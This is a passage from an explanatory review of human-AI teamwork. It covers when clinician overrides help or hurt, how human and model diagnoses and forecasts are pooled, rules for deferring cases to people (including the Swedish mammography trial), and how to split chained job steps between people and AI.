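- team's score − person's score = helpful switches − harmful switches − penalty

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, then made a final decision. In one study, orthopaedic surgeons looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. They made 45 justified overrides of the AI and 9 unjustified ones, a net gain of 36. In cases where they had first agreed with the AI, they abandoned 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a net loss of 6. Their final decisions were therefore right in 30 more of the 288 cases than the AI's answers. They were also right in 27 more cases than the surgeons alone, because 38 helpful switches to the AI's answer outnumbered 5 harmful ones by 33, and the net loss of 6 reduced that to 27. The study used only 12 X-ray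 images, so the 288 decisions are not independent tests.

In the knee MRI study, radiologists made 202 justified overrides and 238 unjustified ones, and the penalty was 10, so the team finished 46 cases behind the AI out of 1,548. The table gives the same calculation for all seven studies.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Penalty | Team minus AI | Team minus person |
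|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 202 | 238 | 10 | −46 | +15 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 71 | 102 | −1 | −30 | +60 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 45 | 9 | 6 | +30 | +27 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 410 | 649 | 49 | −288 | +252 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 336 | 350 | 7 | −21 | +116 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 494 | 345 | −37 | +186 | +70 |
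| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 954 | 251 | −72 | +775 | +359 |

All seven teams beat the clinicians alone, but only three also beat the AI.

### The dominance trap

In the three studies with synergy, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system can prevent synergy if its users do not pick out the cases it gets wrong. They connect it to users relying on the system too much and so correcting it less.

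Their counts support the pattern but not that explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only 9% to 15% of the time, so there was little over-reliance. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. In the knee MRI study, they kept 238 of 284 wrong answers. The teams did worse than the AI mainly because of under-reliance.

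Overriding a program does more harm when the program is stronger. The MRI program was right and the radiologist wrong in 284 cases, and the reverse was true in 223, so the radiologists had more chances to make an unjustified override than a justified one. Leaving the penalty aside, they could beat the program only if they were at least 284/223 = 1.27 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. They kept 91% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08.

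Over-reliance, by contrast, did not prevent synergy. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions gave up a right answer in 36% of the cases where the AI was wrong, more than in any other study. With the AI, they still did better than either they or the AI did alone, because they kept only 23% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

With only seven studies, other differences could explain the results. The AI was simulated in all four studies without synergy but in only one of the three with it. A simulated AI's mistakes may be harder to recognise than a real AI's, which could have a visible cause such as a blurred image.

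### Pooling diagnoses by formula

If people are poor at choosing between their own judgement and a machine's, a formula can combine the two. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases with known answers. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 diagnoses, each a single condition or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

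Physicians and models often name the same disease differently, so the researchers first matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. They then gave each diagnosis 1 point for every list that ranked it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, multiplied these points by a weight for each source's accuracy, and added them up. For example, suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, a model lists a blood clot in the lung and then heart failure, and the two have equal weights. The blood clot earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the pair's diagnosis is a blood clot. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

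Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five pooled did better than 85% of physicians. Even so, adding one physician to any model improved the results, and adding more physicians improved them further. Adding even the weakest model to physicians' judgements usually helped a little. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models, or with all five pooled, also improved the results.

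Groups of several physicians with AI did best. When the aim was to have the right diagnosis in the top three or five, pooling all five models with the physicians was as good as or better than adding only the best model. When only the top diagnosis counted, the better choice depended on the number of physicians. Medical students pooled with models outperformed individual physicians and some groups of physicians.

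The gains came from physicians and models making different mistakes. Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in about a third of those cases, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65% of them. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same wrong disease less often than two models did. This matters more in diagnosis than in a yes-or-no task, where two wrong answers always match. SNOMED CT has more than 83,000 disorders, so points for wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses while points for the right one add up.

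The groups existed only in the calculation, so no physician saw a model's answer or had the chance to reject good advice or accept bad advice. This may be why the results differ so much from the trial of 50 physicians in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which physicians barely improved when they could consult a model that outscored them. The formula weights a model by its record, whatever the physician thinks of it. Zöller and colleagues warn that their gains are probably an upper bound for real clinics, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over common, easy ones. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and a much more accurate model would leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

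### Hybrid forecasting

Forecasters can pool judgements by averaging their probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. Suppose one event happens and another does not. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and the other gives 50% and 10%. Each scores (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. Their averages, 70% and 30%, score 0.09, which is better than either forecaster's score.

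*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the general rule, which dates from the 1990s, that the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus a term for how far their forecasts spread. In the example, an average error of 0.13 minus a spread of 0.04 leaves 0.09. The rule guarantees that the average beats the typical member, but not that it beats the best one. If one forecaster is much better than the others, averaging moves that forecaster's answers towards their worse ones.

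*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and model predictions of which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The researchers collected every forecast while the projects were still open, so no model could have learned the results in training. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, against 0.45 for the best of three human experts and 0.19 for the pooled judgement of 346 people with managerial experience. A plain average of the best model's and best expert's rankings would beat the model's alone only if the correlation between the two were below about 0.3. The correlations between the experts and the top models ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.58, so a gain was far from certain.

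People can also outperform models. *ForecastGym* (2026) compares language models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The market scored 0.176 and the best of four models 0.217, where lower is better. Blends that gave the market 50% and 80% of the weight scored 0.189 and 0.179, both worse than the market alone. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of several models had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. An earlier study had found no clear difference between a crowd of models and a crowd of people, but those people were volunteers who each forecast once and did not trade. How much a model can add therefore depends on how well people have already pooled their information.

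Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a forecaster who knows only a plausible range for the AI's accuracy and wants a rule that does no worse than ignoring the AI anywhere in that range. They proved that such a rule can improve on ignoring the AI only if γ < δv. Here γ (gamma) is the largest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors, δ (delta) is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise. If δ = 0.5 and v = 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. For a better human forecaster, with v = 0.1, it must be below 0.05. If the errors are negatively correlated, the condition holds as long as the AI's forecast is known to be informative.

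The errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments whose results people and models tried to predict. Combining the human and model forecasts with a cautious rule gave a squared error of 0.154 on ForecastBench, the same as well-calibrated human forecasts alone. On the survey experiments, it reduced the error by about 3%.

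The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike the people and the model were. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts miss in the same direction, so errors are correlated even between forecasters who reason differently. These shared surprises still limit what a second opinion can add. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only negative correlation from any prompt tested. The combined error on the survey experiments was then about 6% lower than for people alone.

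*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told it to be overconfident, though the study could not show why. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review, concludes that hybrid forecasts are often more accurate but that researchers still know too little about managing the correlation between human and machine forecasts.

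### What confidence displays and explanations do

Designers often try to help people judge when to override the AI by showing its confidence or explaining its answer. For the team to outperform the AI alone, this information has to increase justified overrides or reduce unjustified ones, but the two often rise or fall together.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications. Across all groups, people overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all judgements and correct advice in 20.8%. Their accuracy was therefore 75 + 9.7 − 20.8 = 63.9%, lower than if they had always followed the AI.

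Explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Accuracy rose mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had usually been wrong, agreeing with it more often would have lowered accuracy.

Showing the separate assessments changed behaviour only when they agreed. People then followed 80.0% of correct advice, up from 70.8%, but overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. The researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence of accuracy. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating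 overlapping evidence as independent. In its model, if a person does this and has enough information in common with the AI, working together is never the best option, however capable the AI is.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept advice that contradicted them, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point of confidence. That resistance helps if confident people are usually right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to under-rely on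 the AI. It also describes a study of 301 people in which longer explanations made users more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some designs help people judge when to accept the AI's answer. In a question-answering game, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. One likely reason is that people can check such evidence, whereas an account of how the AI reasoned gives them nothing new about the case. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people who received one-way advice with explanations achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that a perfect referee would have, which leaves a lot of room for better designs.

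Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. This keeps their judgement independent, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that making people think before deciding reduces over-reliance. But all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed worked this way, and in five of them clinicians kept most of their wrong answers after seeing the right one. No comparison group that saw the AI first is reported for these studies, so it is unclear whether answering first made clinicians less willing to change their minds.

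## Deciding which cases go to a person and which to the machine

If a person and a program both judge every case, the person spends at least as much time as they would working alone. Deferral, also called triage, saves some of that time because the program decides the cases it handles well and passes the others to a person. Researchers use "selective prediction" for the program's part, which is to answer only when it is confident enough.

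For each case, the program produces an answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. A routing rule compares this with the probability that a person would get the case wrong, and with the cost of the person's time. The case should go to the person when

(machine's error probability − person's error probability) × cost of an error > cost of the person's time.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000, a person gets 5% of cases wrong, and the person's time costs $10 a case. A decision by the person then costs $60 on average, $50 for errors and $10 for time. A decision by the machine costs $1,000 times its error probability, so a case should go to the person when that probability is above 6%. The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases of varying difficulty.

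| Cases | Machine's error probability | Cost per case, machine | Cost per case, person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | $10 | $60 | Machine |
| 150 | 10% | $100 | $60 | Person |
| 50 | 30% | $300 | $60 | Person |

The machine alone would make 38 errors and cost $38,000. People alone would make 50 errors and cost $60,000. Deferral would reduce this to 18 errors and $20,000, so the hybrid shows synergy even though the machine is more accurate than the person on average.

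The saving depends on the machine's ability to identify its own likely mistakes. If people reviewed cases at random, each review would lose $22 on average, because the person is less accurate than the machine. With sorting, a review saves $240 on each of the 50 hardest cases and $40 on each of the next 150. Sorting therefore makes a person's time more valuable up to the 200th case, after which each further review loses $50. Greater machine accuracy makes a person's time less valuable. If the machine's error probabilities all halved, only the 50 hardest cases would be worth reviewing, and each review would save $90 instead of $240.

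### Training a program to defer

The older approach, rejection learning, penalizes a program during training by a fixed amount for each case it passes to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the person's actual error on that case and called the result learning to defer. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

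Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor because the program is uncertain about them. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide them itself. Likewise, if a doctor's judgements are biased against one group of patients, a less biased program should pass on fewer of that group's cases. The researchers tested the method with simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

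Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, pair a classifier with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. If only errors matter, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Adding a charge for the expert's time gives the dollar rule above.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule for handing cases to an expert together, by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. A program that sorts pictures into ten categories gets an eleventh output. For each training picture, training strengthens the correct category, and it also strengthens "ask the expert" if the expert labelled that picture correctly. They proved that this leads to the best rule if the program is flexible enough and has enough data.

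Training the classifier for its own accuracy and adding the rejector afterwards can produce a worse human-machine pair, though it is simpler. Suppose a hospital has 600 X-rays of adults and 400 of children, and a small program cannot learn both kinds well. Trained for its own accuracy, it gets 85% of each kind right, or 850 in all. Trained mainly on children's X-rays, it gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the adults', or 740 in all. The radiologist gets 98% of the adults' right and 70% of the children's. If the adults' X-rays go to the radiologist and the children's to the program, the pair gets 928 right with the first program and 968 with the second, even though the second is less accurate alone.

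*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) generalizes this result. The best model for full automation is not the best for triage if the cases that go to people would, on average, still have moved its settings in some direction during training. Using it for triage may reduce performance only slightly if the model is large and has plenty of data, since it can then learn both kinds of X-ray. Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited.

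Finding the best classifier and rejector together is also a hard computational problem. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied a simple version in which the classifier and rejector each divide cases into two groups with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. If one line separates ill from healthy patients perfectly, a computer can find it quickly. With deferral, even if some pair of lines would make the team perfect, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

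The proof assumes a person who always answers "healthy". The human-AI team then answers "ill" only when the rejector keeps the case for the classifier and the classifier labels it ill. Learning the rejector and classifier together therefore means finding two lines from examples that reveal only their combined effect, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

This result applies to the worst case. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate one for larger ones. The exact method can limit the share of cases sent to people, for clinics with few staff. With a limit, the cases with the largest expected saving go to people first, which raises the threshold above 6% in the example. Data can be harder to get than computing time, because each training case needs both the person's answer and the correct one. For X-rays, the correct answer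 might be the consensus of three or more other radiologists.

### Eye photographs

An early test on medical images showed that dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm can produce fewer errors than full automation, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the doctors. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used photographs of the back of the eye to decide which patients with diabetes needed a specialist. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. They trained two more networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors'. They gave the algorithm the images on which its predicted advantage was largest and divided the doctors' effort among the rest. The error rate fell to about 3.5%.

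Part of the gain came from moving doctors' time from some images to others. The researchers could identify a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, so doctors' work there was wasted. If doctors have time for 100 readings of 100 images, giving half the images to the algorithm leaves two readings for each of the others. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on only about 5% of images, so having one doctor read each image would have helped on few of them.

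When Raghu and colleagues sorted the images by the true error rates, which nobody would know in practice, the gains were much larger. They suggest that predicting errors better might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. The doctors' grades came from existing records, so the study could not show how doctors behave when they receive only the difficult images.

### The Swedish mammography trial

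The strongest field test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.

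In the study Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. At least one radiologist read every examination and radiologists made the final decision, so the AI determined only how many radiologists read each one.

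Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. More cancers were detected in the AI group (338 against 262, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women), and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. In situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and carry the greater risk of unnecessary treatment, rose from 45 to 68, although about half of the increase was high-grade. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the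 other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just below that. The trial shows that halving the reading for most scans did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not establish that AI reduced them. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were given the all-clear.

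The safety analysis of the first 80,033 women by Lång and colleagues shows why the sorting saved so much work. The cancers in the AI group were distributed as follows.

| AI risk score | Women screened | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, one radiologist would need about 100 hours to find a cancer among the examinations with the lowest scores and 17 minutes among those with the highest. A second radiologist reading the low-risk group would spend another 100 hours for each cancer the first had found, and could add only the cancers the first had missed. Under the deferral rule, that second reading is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is extremely harmful or the first reader misses many.

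MASAI changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the sorting contributed to the extra detections. Removing a second reader should not by itself find more cancers. The marks and visible scores are a more likely cause. They would have made each reading of a high-risk examination more productive, while the AI replaced the second reader elsewhere. The trial had no AI-only group, so its results show human augmentation but cannot establish synergy. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

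### Exam scoring in Texas

Texas uses a similar arrangement for written answers in its state school exams. According to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine scores the answers first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency had built the engine using 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, and that answers go to people when the engine's confidence is low. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

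Most of this saving is substitution, since the engine gives scores a person would otherwise have given. The engine's confidence also has a narrower meaning than confidence does in the deferral rule. San Antonio Report explains that it represents how likely the score is to match a human scorer's. It cannot be used to identify answers that human scorers themselves score unreliably.

Low scores have led the state to take over school districts, so districts have disputed the results. The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores after human rescoring in December 2025. About a third of the tests that Dallas sent for rescoring also went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. These figures are weak evidence that the engine scores too low, because districts choose which tests to send and an answer with a score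 of zero can only go up. Rescoring also shows whether the engine and a person agree but not which of them is right, as an opinion quoted in the same article suggests. A random sample, scored by several people who did not know the engine's score, would be a better test.

### When the machine learns the deferred cases

Developers can use a person's answers to deferred cases to train a replacement for that person. Jakubik, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, built such a system for sorting pictures. Its general model was trained on ten everyday categories, such as cars and aeroplanes. The researchers then mixed in pictures of clothing, handwritten digits and house numbers, which were not in its training data. At first, pictures that looked unfamiliar went to a person. The person's labels were used to train specialised models, and each of these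 began taking cases once it passed 95% accuracy in testing. A picture then went to the person only if no specialised model accepted it or several did.

In the best version, the share of pictures going to a person fell from 73% to zero over 30 rounds, and accuracy rose from 75% to 92%. That version used a gating model, a separate network trained to assign pictures to specialists. Another version also reached 92% but still sent 39% of pictures to the person.

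The experiment used a simulated person who never made mistakes, so the labels were better than real ones would be. The final test also contained only kinds of picture that had already appeared. The gating model is slow to cope with a new kind because a person must first label enough examples of it. The saving comes from the machine replacing human work, and every label makes the next human answer of the same kind less valuable, so human work keeps its value only where new kinds of case keep arriving.

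### What breaks the rule

The rule needs an accurate estimate of the machine's error on each case. If a program estimates a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 12%, the rule in the opening example leaves the case to the machine and loses $60. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds to match records in a database, accepting likely matches, rejecting unlikely ones and sending those in between to a person. Its forecast of how accuracy improves with more human review assumes that the program's probabilities are calibrated. Raghu and colleagues could not use their network's raw probabilities as error estimates, because neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

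An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The thresholds were chosen on half of the cases and checked on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts better. Across all 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

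Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. A very cautious threshold can fail in a similar way. In a factory inspection test, *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) required 90% confidence and sent 237 of 270 images to people. The program was right on the other 33, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of about 10%, so the test could not show that the program meets a 6% error limit.

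Accurate estimates can also go out of date when new kinds of case arrive, as in the picture-sorting experiment, or when the supplier updates the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the mammography program on the same screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That is an improvement, but a score of 9 no longer means what it did when MASAI tested single reading with the older version. Lång and colleagues say that clinics using these systems need to monitor their performance.

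The person's error rate is just as important, and deferral can raise it, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. Suppose the person in the opening example is wrong on 5% of all cases but on 15% of the 200 that the machine passes on. Each review then costs $160, and the total rises from $20,000 to $40,000, which is more than the $38,000 for the machine alone. The right threshold is then 16%, which sends only the 50 hardest cases to the person and brings the total to $31,000.

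Knowing that a case has been classed as difficult may also change how people judge it. The MASAI researchers hoped this would help, because radiologists who know that cancer is likely may miss less of it. They also warned that radiologists could come to rely more on the AI over time.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians would be right on 90% of the deferred audits. Both systems met the target on that assumption. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still have met it with clinicians who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4's needed 81%. An organisation can estimate how accurate its own people are by having a second person independently judge some of the deferred cases. It can also send people a random sample of the cases the machine would have kept, to check whether the machine's error estimates still hold.

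## Splitting the steps of a job between people and AI

Deferral gives each whole case to a person or a machine. Many jobs can also be split within a case, into steps that either a person or an AI system could do. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it.

The standard rule for dividing such work is comparative advantage, which assigns each step to whoever gives up less other work by doing it. Suppose a person needs an hour to search a set of contracts and an hour to write a memo about them, while an AI system needs one minute for the search and 20 for the memo. The AI is faster at both, but each minute of its time saves 60 minutes of human searching and only three of human writing. If AI time is scarce, the AI should search and the person should write. If AI time is abundant, only the person's time matters,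 and the AI should do any step that the person can request and check faster than they could do it.

Either way, the rule applies to each step separately. It can fail when steps follow one another, because each time work passes from AI to a person, the person has to spend time checking what the AI produced before building on it.

### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must succeed. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and the person checks the result. The AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, and the person then checks only the last output. In the data scientist's job, the AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and the person would check only the report.

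The paper calls an AI step "augmented" if a person checks it and "automated" if nobody does. A step can be "augmented" without human augmentation, because a checked AI step may still take longer or turn out worse than if the person had done it alone.

If the AI succeeds at a step with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average. The person spends time t on each attempt, requesting the work and checking it, so the expected human time is t/q. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, and the person repeats the whole chain until that happens. Its expected human time is therefore

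checking time of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

The paper's main example has three steps, with times that could be in minutes.

| Step | By hand | One request and check | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, steps 1 and 2 should go to the person and step 3 to the AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps as a single chain, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.26, so it takes about 3.9 attempts at 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes.

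In the chain, the AI does step 2 even though it usually fails and the person could do it in about half the time. The chain saves time because the person doesn't have to do or check step 1, which would take 25 minutes either way. Step 2 is included because it falls between step 1 and the final check. Without step 1, chaining steps 2 and 3 would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

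Demirer and colleagues prove that for any step, some combination of neighbouring steps makes it cheapest to give that step to the AI, however large the person's advantage at it. They also prove that when the AI becomes more reliable at a step or its neighbours, the step never moves back from the AI to the person, provided the rest of the job stays the same.

### Why order matters and gains come suddenly

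Consider a job with two hard steps and two easy ones. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Neither kind is worth giving to the AI on its own, because even an easy step would take an average of 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes of checking. If easy and hard steps alternate, letting the AI do several in a row with one check doesn't save time either, so the person does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can do both with one check, which takes an average of 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16 by hand. Changing only the order of the steps cuts the total to 24.2 minutes, with the AI doing half of them.

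The paper summarises this with a fragmentation index. Imagine someone who can foresee which steps the AI would get right at the first attempt. They put each unbroken run of successes into one chain and do every other step separately, in whichever way is cheaper. The index is the average cost of this plan over all the ways the AI's attempts could turn out. If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the index is

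Σ(1 − qᵢ) min(tᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ,

where tᵢ is the time that step i takes by hand. Only the last term depends on the order of the steps. It adds up the products of neighbouring success probabilities, so it is largest, and the index lowest, when the reliable steps sit together. With the probabilities above, it is 0.63 when easy and hard steps alternate and 0.79 when they are grouped. Under the same conditions, the index always lies between a quarter of the cost of the best arrangement and one and a quarter times that cost. This ties it to the real cost, but the range is too wide to rank two similar jobs with confidence.

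Chains also explain why better AI can bring little gain for a long time and then a large one. Steps 2 and 3 from the first example, treated as a two-step job, show this. If α (alpha) is the general quality of the AI, the AI succeeds at the hard step with probability α¹¹ and at the easy one with probability α. The last two columns of the table show how much shorter the job would be if the person checked the easy step one minute faster, or did the hard step by hand one minute faster.

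| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Person's time | Saved by faster checking | Saved by faster handwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Both by hand | 14.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.84 | Hard step by hand, easy step by AI | 10.76 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.92 | Hard step by hand, easy step by AI | 10.35 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.96 | One chain | 6.53 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.00 | One chain | 4.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

Raising α from 0.84 to 0.92 saves 0.41 minutes, while raising it from 0.92 to 1.00 saves 6.35 minutes, because the chain becomes worthwhile just above 0.92. A firm that measured its returns below that point would conclude that better AI hardly helped.

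The last two columns show which human skills the AI makes more valuable. Speed at doing the hard step by hand keeps its full value until the chain forms, then loses all of it. As the AI improves toward the point where the chain is worth using, it complements checking speed, which gains value because a faster checker makes the chain worth using sooner. Past that point, the AI substitutes for checking speed, which loses value because a more reliable AI needs fewer checks.

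Over a longer period, a firm can also change which steps each job includes. In the model, a worker's wage reflects every skill the job needs, so a university pays a professor's rate for wiping the board. Calling in a cheaper worker mid-lecture would waste more time than it saved. AI makes broad jobs cheaper by removing skilled steps. It also favours narrow jobs by making it easier to hand work to a colleague, for instance by drafting the documentation. The model does not predict which effect is stronger.

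### Tests on records of AI use

If firms and workers use AI in chains, steps done with AI should come in runs, and a step should be more likely to be done with AI when the steps next to it are. Jobs should also use AI less when the steps it could do are scattered than when they are grouped. To test these predictions, Demirer and colleagues needed to know, for each step, whether AI could do it, whether people used AI for it, and where it came in the sequence.

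The researchers started with O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks by occupation. In an earlier study, human annotators had judged whether a language model could halve the time needed for each task. The researchers used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see which tasks people brought to an AI. O*NET does not give the order of the tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

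Their other dataset came from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose working groups write down the steps of business processes such as procurement in the order people do them. It has 13,482 steps in 525 groups but no information about AI, so the researchers copied the AI labels from the O*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of the steps had a close enough match, and they treated the rest as steps that AI could not do and did not do.

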